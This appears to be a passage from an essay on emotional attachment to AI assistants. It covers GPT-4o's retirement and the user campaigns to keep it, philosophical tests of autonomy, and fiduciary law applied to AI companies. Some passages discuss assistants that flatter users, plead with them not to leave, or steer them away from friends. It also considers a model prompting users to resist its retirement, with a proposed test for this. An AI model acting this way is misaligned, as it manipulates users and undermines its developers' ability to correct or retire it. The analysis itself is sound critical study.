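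An outage is a simpler test, because the service fails for everyone and nobody has decided to take it away. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* examined the Character.AI forum on Reddit, where posting rose from its usual rate of about 33 posts an hour to roughly 1,000 during an outage on 10 June. Many posts during such outages described what their writers saw as withdrawal, including anxiety and restlessness, and some described lost sleep or neglected responsibilities.

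The Institute doesn't say what share of posts described withdrawal. A surge in posts alone means little, because people also post to ask whether a site is down for everyone. The descriptions of withdrawal are better evidence, and they are consistent with the separation distress that Kirk and colleagues measured in their trial. But an outage lasts hours, too short to tell whether people could do without the app.

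### Two readings of grief

On one reading, grief for an assistant is a sign that it mattered to the user, and it deserves weight like any other loss. People grieve for pets and for friends who move abroad without having to prove that the attachment was sensible. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can give people a sense of security that makes them more resilient. The risk he sees is that the company can hurt attached users by changing the product.

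On the other reading, grief is what we would expect from dependence, since emotional dependence by definition involves distress when the assistant is unavailable. Suppose that 100 users are attached to an assistant, and that 50 of them are dependent while the other 50 have reliance they would endorse. If the assistant disappears and 45 of the dependent users and 40 of the others grieve, then 45 of the 85 grieving users, or 53%, are dependent. Learning that a user is grieving would therefore raise an observer's estimate that the user is dependent only from 50% to 53%.

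Grief can follow even a loss the person chose. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a married man who role-played as a prince protected by a female knight. He noticed he was spending more and more time in that world, uninstalled the app for the sake of his wife and children, and felt empty and broken afterwards. His grief didn't amount to a considered wish to have the knight back.

Some of the distress comes from how a company withdraws an assistant. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss if they were warned before an immersive AI conversation ended, particularly if they were strongly attached. The HBS AI Institute, summarising De Freitas's work on attachment, says abrupt updates can turn a secure attachment into an anxious one because the companion becomes unpredictable. In that case, the distress on the forums would reflect harm caused by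 the withdrawal as well as earlier reliance.

Users' grief is therefore a good reason for a company to give notice and help people save what they value, but much weaker evidence that the company was right to encourage the attachment or that an assistant should offer Ana more of it.

### What would tell the two apart

The studies end too soon to separate chosen reliance from dependence. Lai's study covers nine days, the one by Do and colleagues ends 14 days after each change, and De Freitas's ends after 30. Wu's continues for more than six weeks after GPT-4o's retirement, but it counts posts instead of following individual users. Asking the same users several months later would give more useful evidence.

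| Some months after the loss | Suggests chosen reliance | Suggests dependence |
|---|---|---|
| How they judge their past use | They are glad of it and would choose it again | They are relieved that it ended, or wish they had stopped sooner |
| Sleep, work and time with other people | Much as before, or worse because they lost real support | Better than before the loss |
| What they did next | Found a substitute, or went without | Kept trying to get it back while wanting to stop |

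Poonsiriwong and colleagues come closest to the last row. They closely read about 800 posts and found that people who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure, while people who thought their companion could be restored often kept trying to repair it. One user repeatedly fed old conversations into a new system, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again", and called this an addiction. But trying to rebuild a companion isn't a bad sign in itself. The Reddit community studied in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) exchanges advice on preserving companions across updates, much as people might save letters.

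Later judgements have a weakness too, since people get used to a loss. Someone who later says that losing GPT-4o was for the best may only have adjusted to being without it. A company could reduce this problem by retiring a model for a random half of its users a few months before the rest, with fair notice to everyone, and questioning both halves before and after. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from regular use in ChatGPT on a single day, so there was no such comparison.

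### Campaigns to keep a model

Attachment can also limit what a company can change. After the protests of August 2025, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT, citing feedback from subscribers, and kept it there for about six more months. Yet OpenAI had named a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance", compared with GPT-4o, as one of GPT-5's improvements. Users' attachment thus kept available a model that OpenAI considered worse in this respect. In November, according to Wu, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and added, "I hope it dies soon". He later deleted the post.

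The protection was partial, because in September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Campaigners objected to this as well, and about 8% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about such changes. In February, the loudest protest of the period failed to save the model.

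*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes the campaign as grief over an attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". It also cites a researcher's warning that such attachment is a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. The warning is reasonable, but the description is too dismissive. Many campaigners argued that no equivalent existed or that paying customers should have a say, and people can have good arguments for keeping something they are attached to, such as a local library. OpenAI credits the complaints with improving later models, so a company that ignored every attached user would lose some of its best-informed critics.

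Several steps in the more alarming version of this story are still conjecture. A model that a fifth of users preferred might be very hard to withdraw, even if it were harming some of them, but GPT-4o's share in January was far too small to test that. Lai and Wu studied users' public posts, not their conversations with the model, so neither study can confirm claims that GPT-4o's own messages encouraged the campaigners. A model could encourage them without wanting to survive. If it were sycophantic, it would probably agree with someone who called its retirement cruel, and that person might then campaign with more conviction.

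Researchers could test part of this by telling a model, in many different wordings, that it faces retirement and counting how often it urges the user to act. They can still do this with an older GPT-4o, because the retired models remain available to developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The newest fixed version of GPT-4o available to developers dates from November 2024. OpenAI withdrew the later version that ChatGPT's users had been talking to on 17 February, so only OpenAI could run the test on the model people campaigned to keep.

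## Is a wish the assistant encouraged still the user's own?

Even if GPT-4o encouraged some of the people who campaigned to keep it, they would still have wanted to keep it, and some could have given good reasons for wanting to. OpenAI might still have discounted their wish because its own product had helped create it. Whether that would be fair depends on whether a wish can be a person's own when someone who gains from it helped create it. Two economists argued about this more than sixty years ago in the case of ordinary consumer goods.

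### Galbraith and Hayek

In a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958) called *The Dependence Effect*, John Kenneth Galbraith argued that production creates many of the wants it satisfies, through advertising and through the envy people feel when a neighbour buys something new. Economists of his day justified ever-higher production by pointing to the wants it satisfied, but he thought that satisfying a want of this kind only fills a gap the producer opened. He compared these economists to a kind man who collects money for more hospital beds and doesn't notice that the town doctor is knocking people over with his car to keep the beds full.

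John Kenneth Galbraith thought that if demons gave a man a passion for silk shirts each morning, finding him shirts would be a good deed, however strange the want. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and each new shirt stirred them up further, he might do better to get rid of some demons than to get more shirts.

Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepted that people learn most of their wants from others but denied that this makes those wants unimportant. He thought people are probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex. Nobody wanted novels before novels existed. He had learned his own taste for Jane Austen from others, and schools try to give children such tastes on purpose. If learned wants were unimportant, he argued, literature would be unimportant too.

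Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some force if a producer could deliberately determine what people want. He thought no producer could, because each competes with many others. Even someone who heard from only one producer, he argued, would soon be influenced more by other people's example.

Hayek is right that learning a wish from someone else doesn't count against it, though Galbraith is also right that the company can't treat Ana's wish as independent proof that its assistant does her good. But Galbraith was criticising a justification for production, and his argument doesn't show that the wish isn't Ana's. He also observed that a hungry man doesn't need an advertiser to tell him he needs food. If Ana was lonely before she opened the app, the assistant met a need she already had, and at most created her preference for meeting it this way.

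Competition and other people's example both protect Ben better than Ana. Ben sees how other accountants work, while Ana is less exposed to her friends' example the less she sees of them. Still, her case is not the one Hayek conceded. In the trials described earlier, assistants moved people's wishes by some points on a scale, which falls well short of determining them. To judge influence of that size, we need to know what kind of influence it was.

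### Four tests of whether a wish is one's own

Philosophers treat this as a question about autonomy, which roughly means governing one's own life. Most agree with Hayek that outside influence is unavoidable. Christman (1991) writes in *Autonomy and Personal History* that no person is self-made, so we need an account of when the values we find ourselves with deserve to count as ours.

The best-known account is in Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which distinguishes two kinds of desire. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as open the app. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, another desire. For Frankfurt, it matters most whether a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

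Frankfurt imagines three drug addicts, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict hates his craving and fights it, so when he gives in, he can truthfully say that a force other than his own moved him. The wanton addict has never cared which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. His will isn't free, because he would act on the craving even if he didn't want to. But he has made the craving his own, and Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely.

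Christman asks how a desire developed, and Mele (1993) quotes his conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. The person must not have resisted the desire's development while attending to it or, if they weren't attending, would not have resisted if they had been. Their acceptance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. To apply this test to Ana, we would show her how her wish arose and ask whether she would have tried to stop it. In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, a reply to Mele, Christman (1993) hoped to extend the account to traits and tendencies, which would cover Ana's habit of reaching for the phone at eleven.

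Alfred Mele's own test responds to a stranger example, which Weimer (2009) sets out in *Beyond History*. Two people have exactly the same beliefs and values, but one acquired them by growing up, while brainwashers implanted the other's against her will. A test based only on people's present minds gives the same result for both. Weimer thinks Frankfurt accepts that result, but Mele rejects it. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he treats a value as compelled, roughly, when it reached the person by bypassing their capacities for control over their mental life and they can't get rid of it as a result. Those capacities include assessing one's values rationally and revising them.

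Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about people who stop wanting what they can't have. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, and contrasts it with character planning, in which people knowingly adjust their aims to what is possible. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never properly explains why only the fox's kind of change threatens autonomy. Colburn's explanation is that the influence on the fox is covert, meaning that it could not explain his preference if he were aware of it. If the fox knew that he had stopped wanting the grapes because they were out of reach, he could no longer explain the change by their taste.

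Colburn's idea applies to more than limited options. He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience leaves wanting some. They think they want it because ice cream is nice, and the hidden frames work only as long as they believe this.

### Ana and Ben under four sets of facts

Suppose Ana's assistant has only been prompt, patient and well informed, and she has friends she could ring. If she is glad to be someone who ends the day by talking it over, she meets Frankfurt's condition. She would have no reason to resist the wish if she saw how it arose. Nothing bypassed her judgement, and she hasn't given up on anything out of reach. Her wish is her own on all four tests, and so is Ben's if the assistant earned his trust by tidying his emails well. Ben may never have asked himself whether he wants to want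 this. On that point he would be more like Frankfurt's wanton than the willing addict, though asking him would probably settle it.

The tests give different results when the assistant flatters the user. Suppose the assistant has told Ana, whatever she did, that she was right and her friends were thoughtless. She is happy with her wish, so on Frankfurt's test it is hers. On Christman's test it depends on how she would react to learning that the approval was automatic. The people who called Cheng and colleagues' approving model objective would presumably have minded learning that it had been instructed to approve. On Mele's test the wish is probably hers, because flattery works by giving a person false information to judge from, and Ana could probably drop the wish once she knew. Elster's example of the fox doesn't apply, since her friends are still within reach. But on Colburn's broader version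 the wish is not hers, because she thinks she returns for honest advice and the flattery works only while she thinks so.

The same flattery would affect Ben less, because he wants drafts, which he can judge for himself. If the praise stopped, he would probably still want them, so his wish has a reason that doesn't depend on the praise.

If the assistant pleads with Ana each night not to go, and she stays out of guilt but wishes that guilt didn't move her, she resembles the unwilling addict. If she instead sees herself as a loyal friend and wants the plea to move her, Frankfurt would have to call the wish hers. Christman's test is stricter. She would probably resist if she learned that the program produces such pleas whether or not anyone on the other end will miss her. She passes Mele's test as long as she can stop, as people in the farewell experiments soon did. Ben has nobody to feel guilty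 about, but an assistant could exploit his anxiety by warning him that clients will notice if he writes his own letters. The warning is useful if it is true, but if the assistant gives it to everyone, Ben has the same grounds to object as Ana.

Finally, suppose that the assistant behaves impeccably, but Ana has moved to a town where she knows nobody. She endorses the wish, would not have resisted it, and nothing bypassed her judgement. Only Elster's test raises a doubt, and the result depends on what she tells herself. If she says that she would rather have friends nearby and that the assistant helps in the meantime, she has adjusted knowingly and the wish is hers. If she has decided that people are more trouble than they are worth, but would change her mind as soon as somebody asked her to dinner, she is like the fox. Ben would be in a similar position if his firm had let its junior staff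 go and he had since concluded that juniors' drafts were never any good.

| How Ana's wish arose | Frankfurt: does she want it to move her? | Christman: would she have resisted it? | Mele: did it bypass her judgement and stick? | Elster: did she talk herself out of what she can't have? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good service | Hers | Hers | Hers | Hers |
| Flattery | Hers | Not hers, if she would object to automatic praise | Hers, if she can drop it | Hers, though not on Colburn's version |
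| Guilt at goodbye | Hers only if she is glad that guilt moves her | Probably not hers | Hers, unless she can't stop | Hers |
| No human company | Hers | Hers | Hers | Not hers, if she has soured on people |

### Why the answers differ

Frankfurt's test depends only on the person's present attitude, so any contented user passes it, however the contentment came about. Mele designed his for brainwashing, and ordinary commercial influence rarely goes that far. A wish can fail Elster's test even when the assistant has done nothing wrong. In Ana's case, any fault lies with the new town, and taking the assistant away would leave her with less. Christman's test seems the most useful for preferences the assistant encouraged, because it is the only one of the four that identifies flattery and guilt based on the process that formed the preference, which the assistant's maker controls.

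Christman's original account has a gap, though, that matters more for Ben. Mele describes Alice, an addiction researcher who decides after careful thought to make herself addicted to heroin so that she can study the craving firsthand. Later she concludes that the experiment is too dangerous and wants to get rid of the craving, but can't. Because she chose the craving knowingly, it remains hers on that account. Mele objects that she no longer controls it.

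Ben could become a mild version of Alice. He hands over his letters for good reasons, decides five years later that he wants to write them himself again, and finds that he has forgotten how. By then he may say that letter-writing was always drudgery, as the fox called the grapes he couldn't reach sour. His wish would then fail a condition Weimer proposes, that a wish remains a person's own only while they are willing and able to review it when new evidence comes up, and to drop it if they judge that best. Christman's question about the past and Weimer's about the present cover Ana and Ben better together than either does alone.

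Frankfurt holds that a person can be morally responsible for what he does of his own free will while somebody else is also responsible for his doing it. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, points out that the two addicts equally lack control and differ only in whether the act expresses who they are. So a company could still have to answer for how it encouraged Ana's wish, even if the wish is fully her own.

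### When the user reflects by talking to the assistant

The tests rely on Ana's judgement, and the assistant may have shaped that judgement as well as the wish. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman raised this problem in 1986 with an example that Colburn retells. A woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she didn't have such disobedient wishes. On a theory like Frankfurt's, her wish to be obedient has authority over her reluctance. Friedman thinks the reluctance may better express what the woman herself wants. Colburn adds that the wish to obey could be a case of sour grapes, if her society offers little to independent women.

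Frankfurt considered why a second-order wish should be final, when one could ask for a third-order wish to approve it, and then a fourth. He answered that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one desire, after which no further question arises. But people can identify decisively with desires that others have trained into them, as the obedient wife may.

In one note, Christman objects to theories that require only that a person's desires fit together, because a manipulator could produce an entire coherent life. In another, he considers conditioning so strong that it controls what a person identifies with even after she learns where the preference came from. He excludes influences that inhibit reflection for this reason, but an assistant can affect the outcome of a person's reflection without inhibiting it.

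Suppose that after months of late-night talks with an assistant, Ana asks it whether the talks are good for her. The assistant asks what she gets from them, recalls that she was sleeping badly before they began, and agrees with the conclusion she was leaning towards. She has now thought about her evenings more carefully than most people do. But an agreeable assistant would have supported whichever conclusion she leaned towards, and months of pleasant talks had already inclined her to approve of them. Her approval is good evidence that the talks are good for her only if the conversation could have led her to disapprove.

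If any influence on Ana's reflection meant that the resulting wish wasn't her own, no one's wishes would be their own. Ana's sister would influence her reflection too, and she has an interest in the outcome because she would like to see more of Ana. But Ana knows what her sister wants and can allow for it. She can't easily do that with an assistant whose maker has the conflict of interest described at the start.

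### Time away, other people, or a fuller account

Ana could stop for a month and then decide. This keeps the assistant out of the review, but as with the users who lost GPT-4o, her verdict may change as she gets used to the loss. She would also lose real comfort during the break, especially in the town where she knows nobody. And if the assistant has persuaded her of something, such as that her friends are thoughtless, she will still believe it after a month.

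Talking it over with someone who knows Ana would bring back the corrective that Hayek relied on. Her sister can notice that Ana no longer comes on Thursdays, which the assistant can't see. But her sister may just find chatbots embarrassing, and if Ana gives in to avoid the embarrassment, her new wish is no more her own than the old one. Some people have nobody to ask, and others may find asking harder than they used to if a flattering assistant has made friends and relatives seem like more effort.

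The company could also tell Ana how the wish arose, for instance by describing the part that users' ratings and return visits played. This comes closest to what Christman asks for. But Ana can't learn from general facts how much of her own wish came from the training and how much from a lonely autumn, and nobody else knows either. Learning where a wish came from also doesn't necessarily remove it. Someone who learns about the hidden frames in the cinema may still want ice cream. They then either find their own reasons for eating it or come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving.

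Christman later changed his test to ask whether a person would feel alienated from a desire after sustained reflection on its history. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, assesses this version under the name "non-alienation". Weimer raises a deeper objection, that the person answers with her present mind, so she will feel no alienation if the influence went deep enough. The original question, whether Ana would have resisted, has the same problem when we ask Ana today.

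These repairs fail for different reasons, so they are more useful together. A month's break would not change Ana's belief that her friends are thoughtless, but an evening with them might. Embarrassment in front of her sister would matter less if Ana had first made up her mind alone. If she still wants the nightly talks after a month off, a frank conversation with someone who knows her, and a plain account of how the assistant was trained, it is hard to see what more she should reasonably have to show. Few users will do all this, and those who depend on the assistant most are the least likely to.

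Another approach is to ask what would change Ana's mind, rather than whether she approves. Knutzen's *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (2020) bases autonomy on responsiveness to genuine reasons and values. On that view, if Ana's sister moved to the next street and Ana still turned down every invitation to keep her evenings for the assistant, that would count against the wish being her own. But somebody has to decide which reasons are genuine. Ana may have excellent reasons to avoid her sister, and the company should not rank them.

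### Depending on others

Defenders of relational accounts of autonomy, including Friedman and the philosophers Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, argue that people learn to govern themselves through relationships and go on needing other people to do it. They reject the ideal, assumed in much of this discussion, of a person who withdraws from others and works out alone what she wants. On the relational view, someone who always talks decisions through with a friend is no less autonomous than someone who decides alone. Ana's turning to another voice at night is therefore not suspect in itself. Neither is Ben's relying on someone else's drafts, since accountants relied on clerks long before they had software.

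On such accounts, the test is whether the relationship strengthens or weakens a person's ability to think for herself, disagree and leave. Some versions also hold that living under another's control undermines autonomy even when the person endorses it. That would explain why the obedient wife lacks autonomy without any need to find her true wish. It also takes into account, as the other tests do not, that no company with other customers to consider can change Ana's friend overnight, as OpenAI changed GPT-4o.

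Baumann (2008) suggests judging a theory of autonomy by whether it describes a condition worth having and whether it can be used in moral, legal and personal life. Relational accounts do well on the first test but are harder to apply, because someone has to judge the quality of Ana's relationship with the assistant, and the assistant knows that relationship only as a participant.

Critics of tests like Christman's say they are too demanding, since hardly anyone could say how they came to like their music, their work or their spouse. Christman discusses this objection himself in *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*. Requiring reflection seems to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve, and reflecting can disturb the commitments it examines. For example, examining a friendship every week may make it worse.

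Colburn answers part of this by requiring only that a person be disposed to endorse her values on reflection. A scientist devoted to curing cancer may never have compared that life with others, but her devotion is still her own if she would judge it valuable on reflection. Christman adds that no method of influence is suspect for everyone, because for any method he can imagine a person who autonomously wants to form her choices that way. A man training for a marathon might ask his assistant to cheer him on regardless of his times, and the resulting enthusiasm would be his own because he asked for the encouragement.

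A person's decision can also fall short of an ideal without the person losing the right to make it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates autonomy as a bare capacity to make decisions from autonomy as an ideal that a particular decision may fail to meet. If flattery produced Ana's wish, the wish may fall short of the ideal. But she is still a competent adult choosing how to spend her evenings, and the company that flattered her does not gain the right to choose for her. Without judging Ana, the company can stop flattering her and see whether she still wants to talk.

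## How does the law treat advisers who gain from being kept on?

Deciding whether Ana's wish is her own requires knowing a good deal about her. Judges faced the same difficulty with people who trusted a guardian, a solicitor or a doctor, and they often looked at the adviser's position instead. Many such advisers are fiduciaries, meaning that the law requires them to act for another person's benefit and to avoid or disclose personal gain. Most may still profit when a client stays, but under conditions that tend to be stricter when the client is less able to check the adviser's work or to leave. Judges developed these rules for human advisers, so it is partly guesswork what the rules would require of an AI assistant.

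### The trustee and the market lease

A trustee holds property for someone else's benefit. In Keech v Sandford (1726), a trustee held a lease of the profits of a market for a child. Before the lease expired, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child. judy.legal's *Keech v. Sanford* reports that the landlord refused, because he would have had only a promise to rely on, and a child could not give a binding one. The trustee then took the lease for himself.

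The Lord Chancellor ordered the trustee to hand the lease over to the child, with the profits he had made since the renewal. In the judgment on judy.legal, the Lord Chancellor did not allege fraud, and he admitted that it might seem hard for the trustee to be "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". But he thought it obvious what would happen if trustees could keep leases that landlords had refused to renew for the beneficiary. A trustee who hoped to get the lease himself would have little reason to persuade the landlord to renew it for the child.

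American courts turned this into a rule that a trustee must act solely in the beneficiary's interest. If a trustee buys trust property or otherwise deals with the trust for his own gain, the beneficiary can undo the transaction, and the court will not ask whether the price was fair or the trustee honest. Lawyers call this the "no further inquiry" rule. Langbein's *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (2005) quotes an 1875 Ohio court that struck down such deals "not because there is fraud, but because there may be fraud". In a 1955 Illinois case, a trustee could not defend himself by showing that he had acted in good faith and that the trust had lost nothing.

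The Restatement (Third) of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law by the American Law Institute, endorses the strict rule. Loring and Rounds (2026) quote its reasons in *A Trustee's Handbook*. A trustee manages the property for years and keeps the records, so misconduct is easy to hide and the evidence may be gone by the time anyone looks. Beneficiaries often lack the experience and money to investigate. The rule is therefore meant to remove the temptation instead of trying to catch the trustees who give in to it. The Restatement allows exceptions, for example where the trust's terms or a court have authorised the deal.

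Much of this describes Ana's position. The company runs the assistant and holds the records, and she can't easily tell whether a reply served her or the company's revenue. But a trustee can usually avoid the temptation easily, since he can invest his own money anywhere except in the trust, while a company that sells conversation can't avoid gaining when a customer wants more of it. If the strict rule applied to that gain, Ana could reclaim her subscription fees even if the conversations had done her good, and nobody could afford to sell her an assistant.

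Trust law doesn't go that far even with trustees. The traditional English rule made them serve unpaid, because their pay would come out of the beneficiary's money. American law allows reasonable pay, since skilled people won't do the work for free. A similar rule for assistants would let the company charge Ana a reasonable fee but forbid gains it could easily do without. For example, it doesn't need to choose between model versions by how many users return the next day, as OpenAI partly did before the GPT-4o update.

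### Langbein and Leslie on the strict rule

Langbein, a trust lawyer at Yale, thinks the strict rule is out of date. Judges settled on it two centuries ago, when the courts that supervised trusts were bad at establishing facts and a rule that avoided fact-finding made sense. Courts are now better at this, and trustees have to keep and disclose better records. He also thinks many conflicts do no harm. People constantly balance their own interests against their children's, and a widow's trustee is often one of the children who will inherit what she doesn't spend.

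He proposes a "best interest" test. The law would still presume that a trustee who gains from a transaction has been disloyal, but the trustee could rebut the presumption by proving that the deal was prudent and in the beneficiary's best interest. He would have to show that a prudent trustee would have expected the deal to benefit the beneficiary, not just that he believed it would. If he could prudently have asked a court for approval beforehand and did not, he should also pay the beneficiary's reasonable legal costs.

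The law professor Melanie Leslie replied the same year in the William & Mary Law Review with "In Defense of the No Further Inquiry Rule". She is less confident than Langbein that anyone will notice a disloyal trustee. Langbein trusts the lawyers who draft trusts to keep trustees honest, because those lawyers deal with the same trust companies repeatedly. According to Langbein, Leslie fears that the lawyers will instead try to please the companies in the hope of future business.

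The disagreement is largely about how much wrongdoing is discovered. Suppose trustees want to make 100 deals that also benefit themselves. Ninety would each gain the trust $1,000, and ten would each cost it $20,000. Banning all of them gives up $90,000 in gains and avoids $200,000 in losses. Allowing the deals and examining the suspicious ones does better only if the courts prevent or recover more than 55% of the losses, and legal costs would raise that threshold. Langbein's argument assumes that the courts would prevent or recover a high share of the losses, and Leslie's assumes a low one.

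Each of them could cite facts about assistants. The company has a complete record of what its assistant told Ana, while no trustee has a complete record of his conversations. But Ana would have to suspect something before she asked a court to examine how the company trained the assistant, and what is wrong may be a slight bias across millions of replies. *In breach-of-trust litigation where adequacy of fiduciary disclosure is in question* describes a similar problem in a 2025 Montana case. A trustee had leased trust land to a business that employed him, and he opposed the beneficiaries' request for the business's records. The state's supreme court held that beneficiaries need not prove a breach before they can get the information reasonably needed to prevent one. A similar right might matter more to users of assistants than the choice between the two tests, because both tests depend on what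 the company knows.

Lawmakers have moved some way towards Langbein's position. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that many American states have adopted, uses a rebuttable presumption when a trustee deals with a close relative or an affiliated business. Loring and Rounds regard such changes as a weakening of the duty. Langbein is still wary of trustees. In 2019, when he received a prize for his work on fiduciary law, he spoke about how trust law's core principles are routinely compromised and how to prevent abuse (Advisor Perspectives, *John Langbein Awarded the Frankel Fiduciary Prize*, 2019).

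### What valid consent requires

Agency law covers people who act on someone else's behalf, such as an estate agent or a buyer. An agent must be loyal too, but the principal who hired him can usually dismiss him at will, and can also allow a transaction from which he gains. Langbein thinks strictness about loyalty causes less trouble here than in trusts, because the agent only has to persuade one living person, who will refuse a bad deal, whereas a trustee often answers to the wishes of someone who has died.

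Ana and Ben are closer to principals than to the child in Keech, because they are adults who chose the service and can cancel it. Consent is therefore the rule that fits them most naturally, but a click on "I agree" would rarely meet its requirements. A trustee can rely on a beneficiary's consent only if she knew her rights and the important facts that the trustee knew or should have known. If the trustee stands to gain, the terms must also be fair and reasonable. JD Supra's *When a written informed consent to a lawyer’s or trustee’s self-dealing* adds that giving a client the facts is not enough when she waives part of a lawyer's loyalty, because she must actually understand what she is giving up.

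The company would have to tell Ana more than that it wants her to renew. She doesn't know whether it chose this version of the assistant partly because people came back to it, or what its records suggest about users who talk as much as she does. Nobody can tell her how much of her wish came from the assistant, but the legal standard covers only what the adviser knew or should have known. If the company's own tests had found that nightly users sleep worse, it would have to tell her. If it had not checked, she could ask whether it should have.

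Ben's consent is easier to get right than Ana's. He needs to know whether the company earns more when he hands over more work, and how often the assistant gets figures wrong. He can then ask a colleague whether the arrangement is a good one. Ana's explanation would probably come from the assistant itself.

Company law handles this conflict of interest by giving the decision to someone else. A director who wants to sell something to his own company must disclose his interest to the other directors, who then decide whether the deal is fair to the company. If he skips these steps, some states make him prove in court that it was fair. An AI company could give decisions about companionship and dependence to staff or outsiders whose pay doesn't depend on growth. Outsiders would probably do better than staff, since Langbein cites the corporate lawyer Melvin Eisenberg's warning that directors are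 unlikely to be as wary of a colleague as they would be of a stranger.

### When trust and a large benefit shift the burden of proof

A person can consent with full knowledge and still not be acting freely. In English law, the doctrine of undue influence lets people undo a gift or contract that someone obtained by abusing influence over them. In the best-known example, Allcard v Skinner (1887), a woman had joined a religious sisterhood and given it almost all her property through its superior. The rules discouraged sisters from seeking outside advice without the superior's permission. The judges thought she could have recovered what remained of the money, but a majority held that she had waited too long, since she sued about six years after leaving the order.

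The House of Lords set out how the doctrine of undue influence works in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001). Most of the eight appeals concerned wives who had put up their share of the family home as security for their husbands' business debts. Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading opinion, explained that a person who alleges undue influence must normally prove it, but that two facts together will usually shift the burden to the other party. The first is that the person placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that the other party gained ascendancy over them. The second is that the transaction "calls for explanation". The court will then infer undue influence unless the other party produces evidence against it.

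In certain relationships, including solicitor and client, doctor and patient, and trustee and beneficiary, the courts presume influence without proof of trust, and no evidence can rebut that presumption. They do not presume that the solicitor, doctor or trustee misused the influence. Lord Nicholls thought it would be absurd to suspect every birthday present from a child to a parent, or every patient's agreement to pay a doctor's reasonable fees. He relied on the test from Allcard of whether a gift is too large to be explained by friendship, charity or other ordinary motives. The greater the disadvantage to the vulnerable person, the better the explanation has to be.

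Ana would probably satisfy the first condition, since she confides in her assistant every night. Her subscription would not satisfy the second, because many people pay $20 a month for something they enjoy, and wanting company at night is an ordinary motive. The case would look different if she asked the assistant whether she should cut down and, by the end of the conversation, had bought a plan costing ten times as much. The same is true if she had spent her savings on gifts for a companion character that claimed to need them.

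Shifting the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin, as it is here. The existing studies leave cause and effect unsettled, so Ana would probably fail if she had to prove that the assistant caused her to withdraw from her friends, and the company might fail if it had to prove that the assistant did not. A company that expected to bear the burden would have a reason to run the larger trial described earlier.

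The company could also answer with proof of independent advice. In Etridge, Lord Nicholls wrote that advice from an outsider can normally be expected to make a person understand what she is about to do, but she may understand it fully and still be under another's influence. The court has to decide on the evidence whether the advice freed her from that influence. According to Estates Gazette, the solicitor doesn't have to approve of the transaction or be satisfied that nobody influenced his client.

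In a chat, independent advice means a view from someone who neither gains from Ana's staying nor learned their manner from the same ratings. A friend or a doctor would qualify, but a rival company's assistant would not, because the company would gain from winning her as a customer. Ana's request affects this safeguard because she has asked the assistant to stop mentioning her friends. Granting it doesn't put her in the position of the sisters, whose access to outside advice was restricted by a rule. She can still call anyone she likes, and an adviser does not have to repeat the suggestion every evening. But an assistant that went on to tell her that her friends wouldn't understand would be discouraging the advice that could later show her choice was free.

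### The psychologist's duty to end therapy

A private therapist loses income when a patient recovers. The ethics code of the American Psychological Association tells psychologists to end therapy when it becomes reasonably clear that the patient no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit, or is being harmed by continuing. They should normally prepare the patient first and suggest other services where appropriate. Many American states use the code in regulating psychologists, so a psychologist who keeps a patient on for the fees can face state discipline.

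This duty doesn't depend on the patient's consent. Even if a patient pleads for another year of sessions that do her no good, the therapist is supposed to tell her it is time to stop. This is therefore the only one of these rules that would directly require an adviser to refuse Ana's request.

Two of its three grounds for ending therapy suit an assistant badly. Therapy is meant to end, and a patient who no longer needs it has succeeded, whereas Ana may simply enjoy the talks and shouldn't have to give them up because she doesn't need them. The third ground, harm, does apply to an assistant, as does the requirement to prepare people for the ending and point them elsewhere. Replika's users got little preparation or referral when the company removed erotic role-play without warning.

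A therapist also knows more than the assistant. She has assessed the patient, agreed on goals with him and perhaps discussed the case with a supervisor, so she can tell when the sessions have stopped helping. Ana never agreed on a goal with the assistant. If she had told it in the autumn that she wanted help until she had settled into a new town, it could ask her in the spring whether she had. Without such a goal, an assistant with a duty to end the service would have to guess at her health from what she types at night. A duty to stop acting as a therapist would be easier to apply, since the assistant could decline to continue a course of treatment and still talk to her about her day.

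### Can a company be loyal to its users?

All these rules assume that the adviser owes the client loyalty. Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that some online companies should owe their users loyalty too. These companies collect sensitive information about people who depend on them, can't see what the companies do and have been encouraged to trust them, much as patients trust doctors. He called such companies information fiduciaries. Their duties would be lighter than a doctor's, since people expect online services to make money from data, but they could not invite people's trust and then use the information against them.

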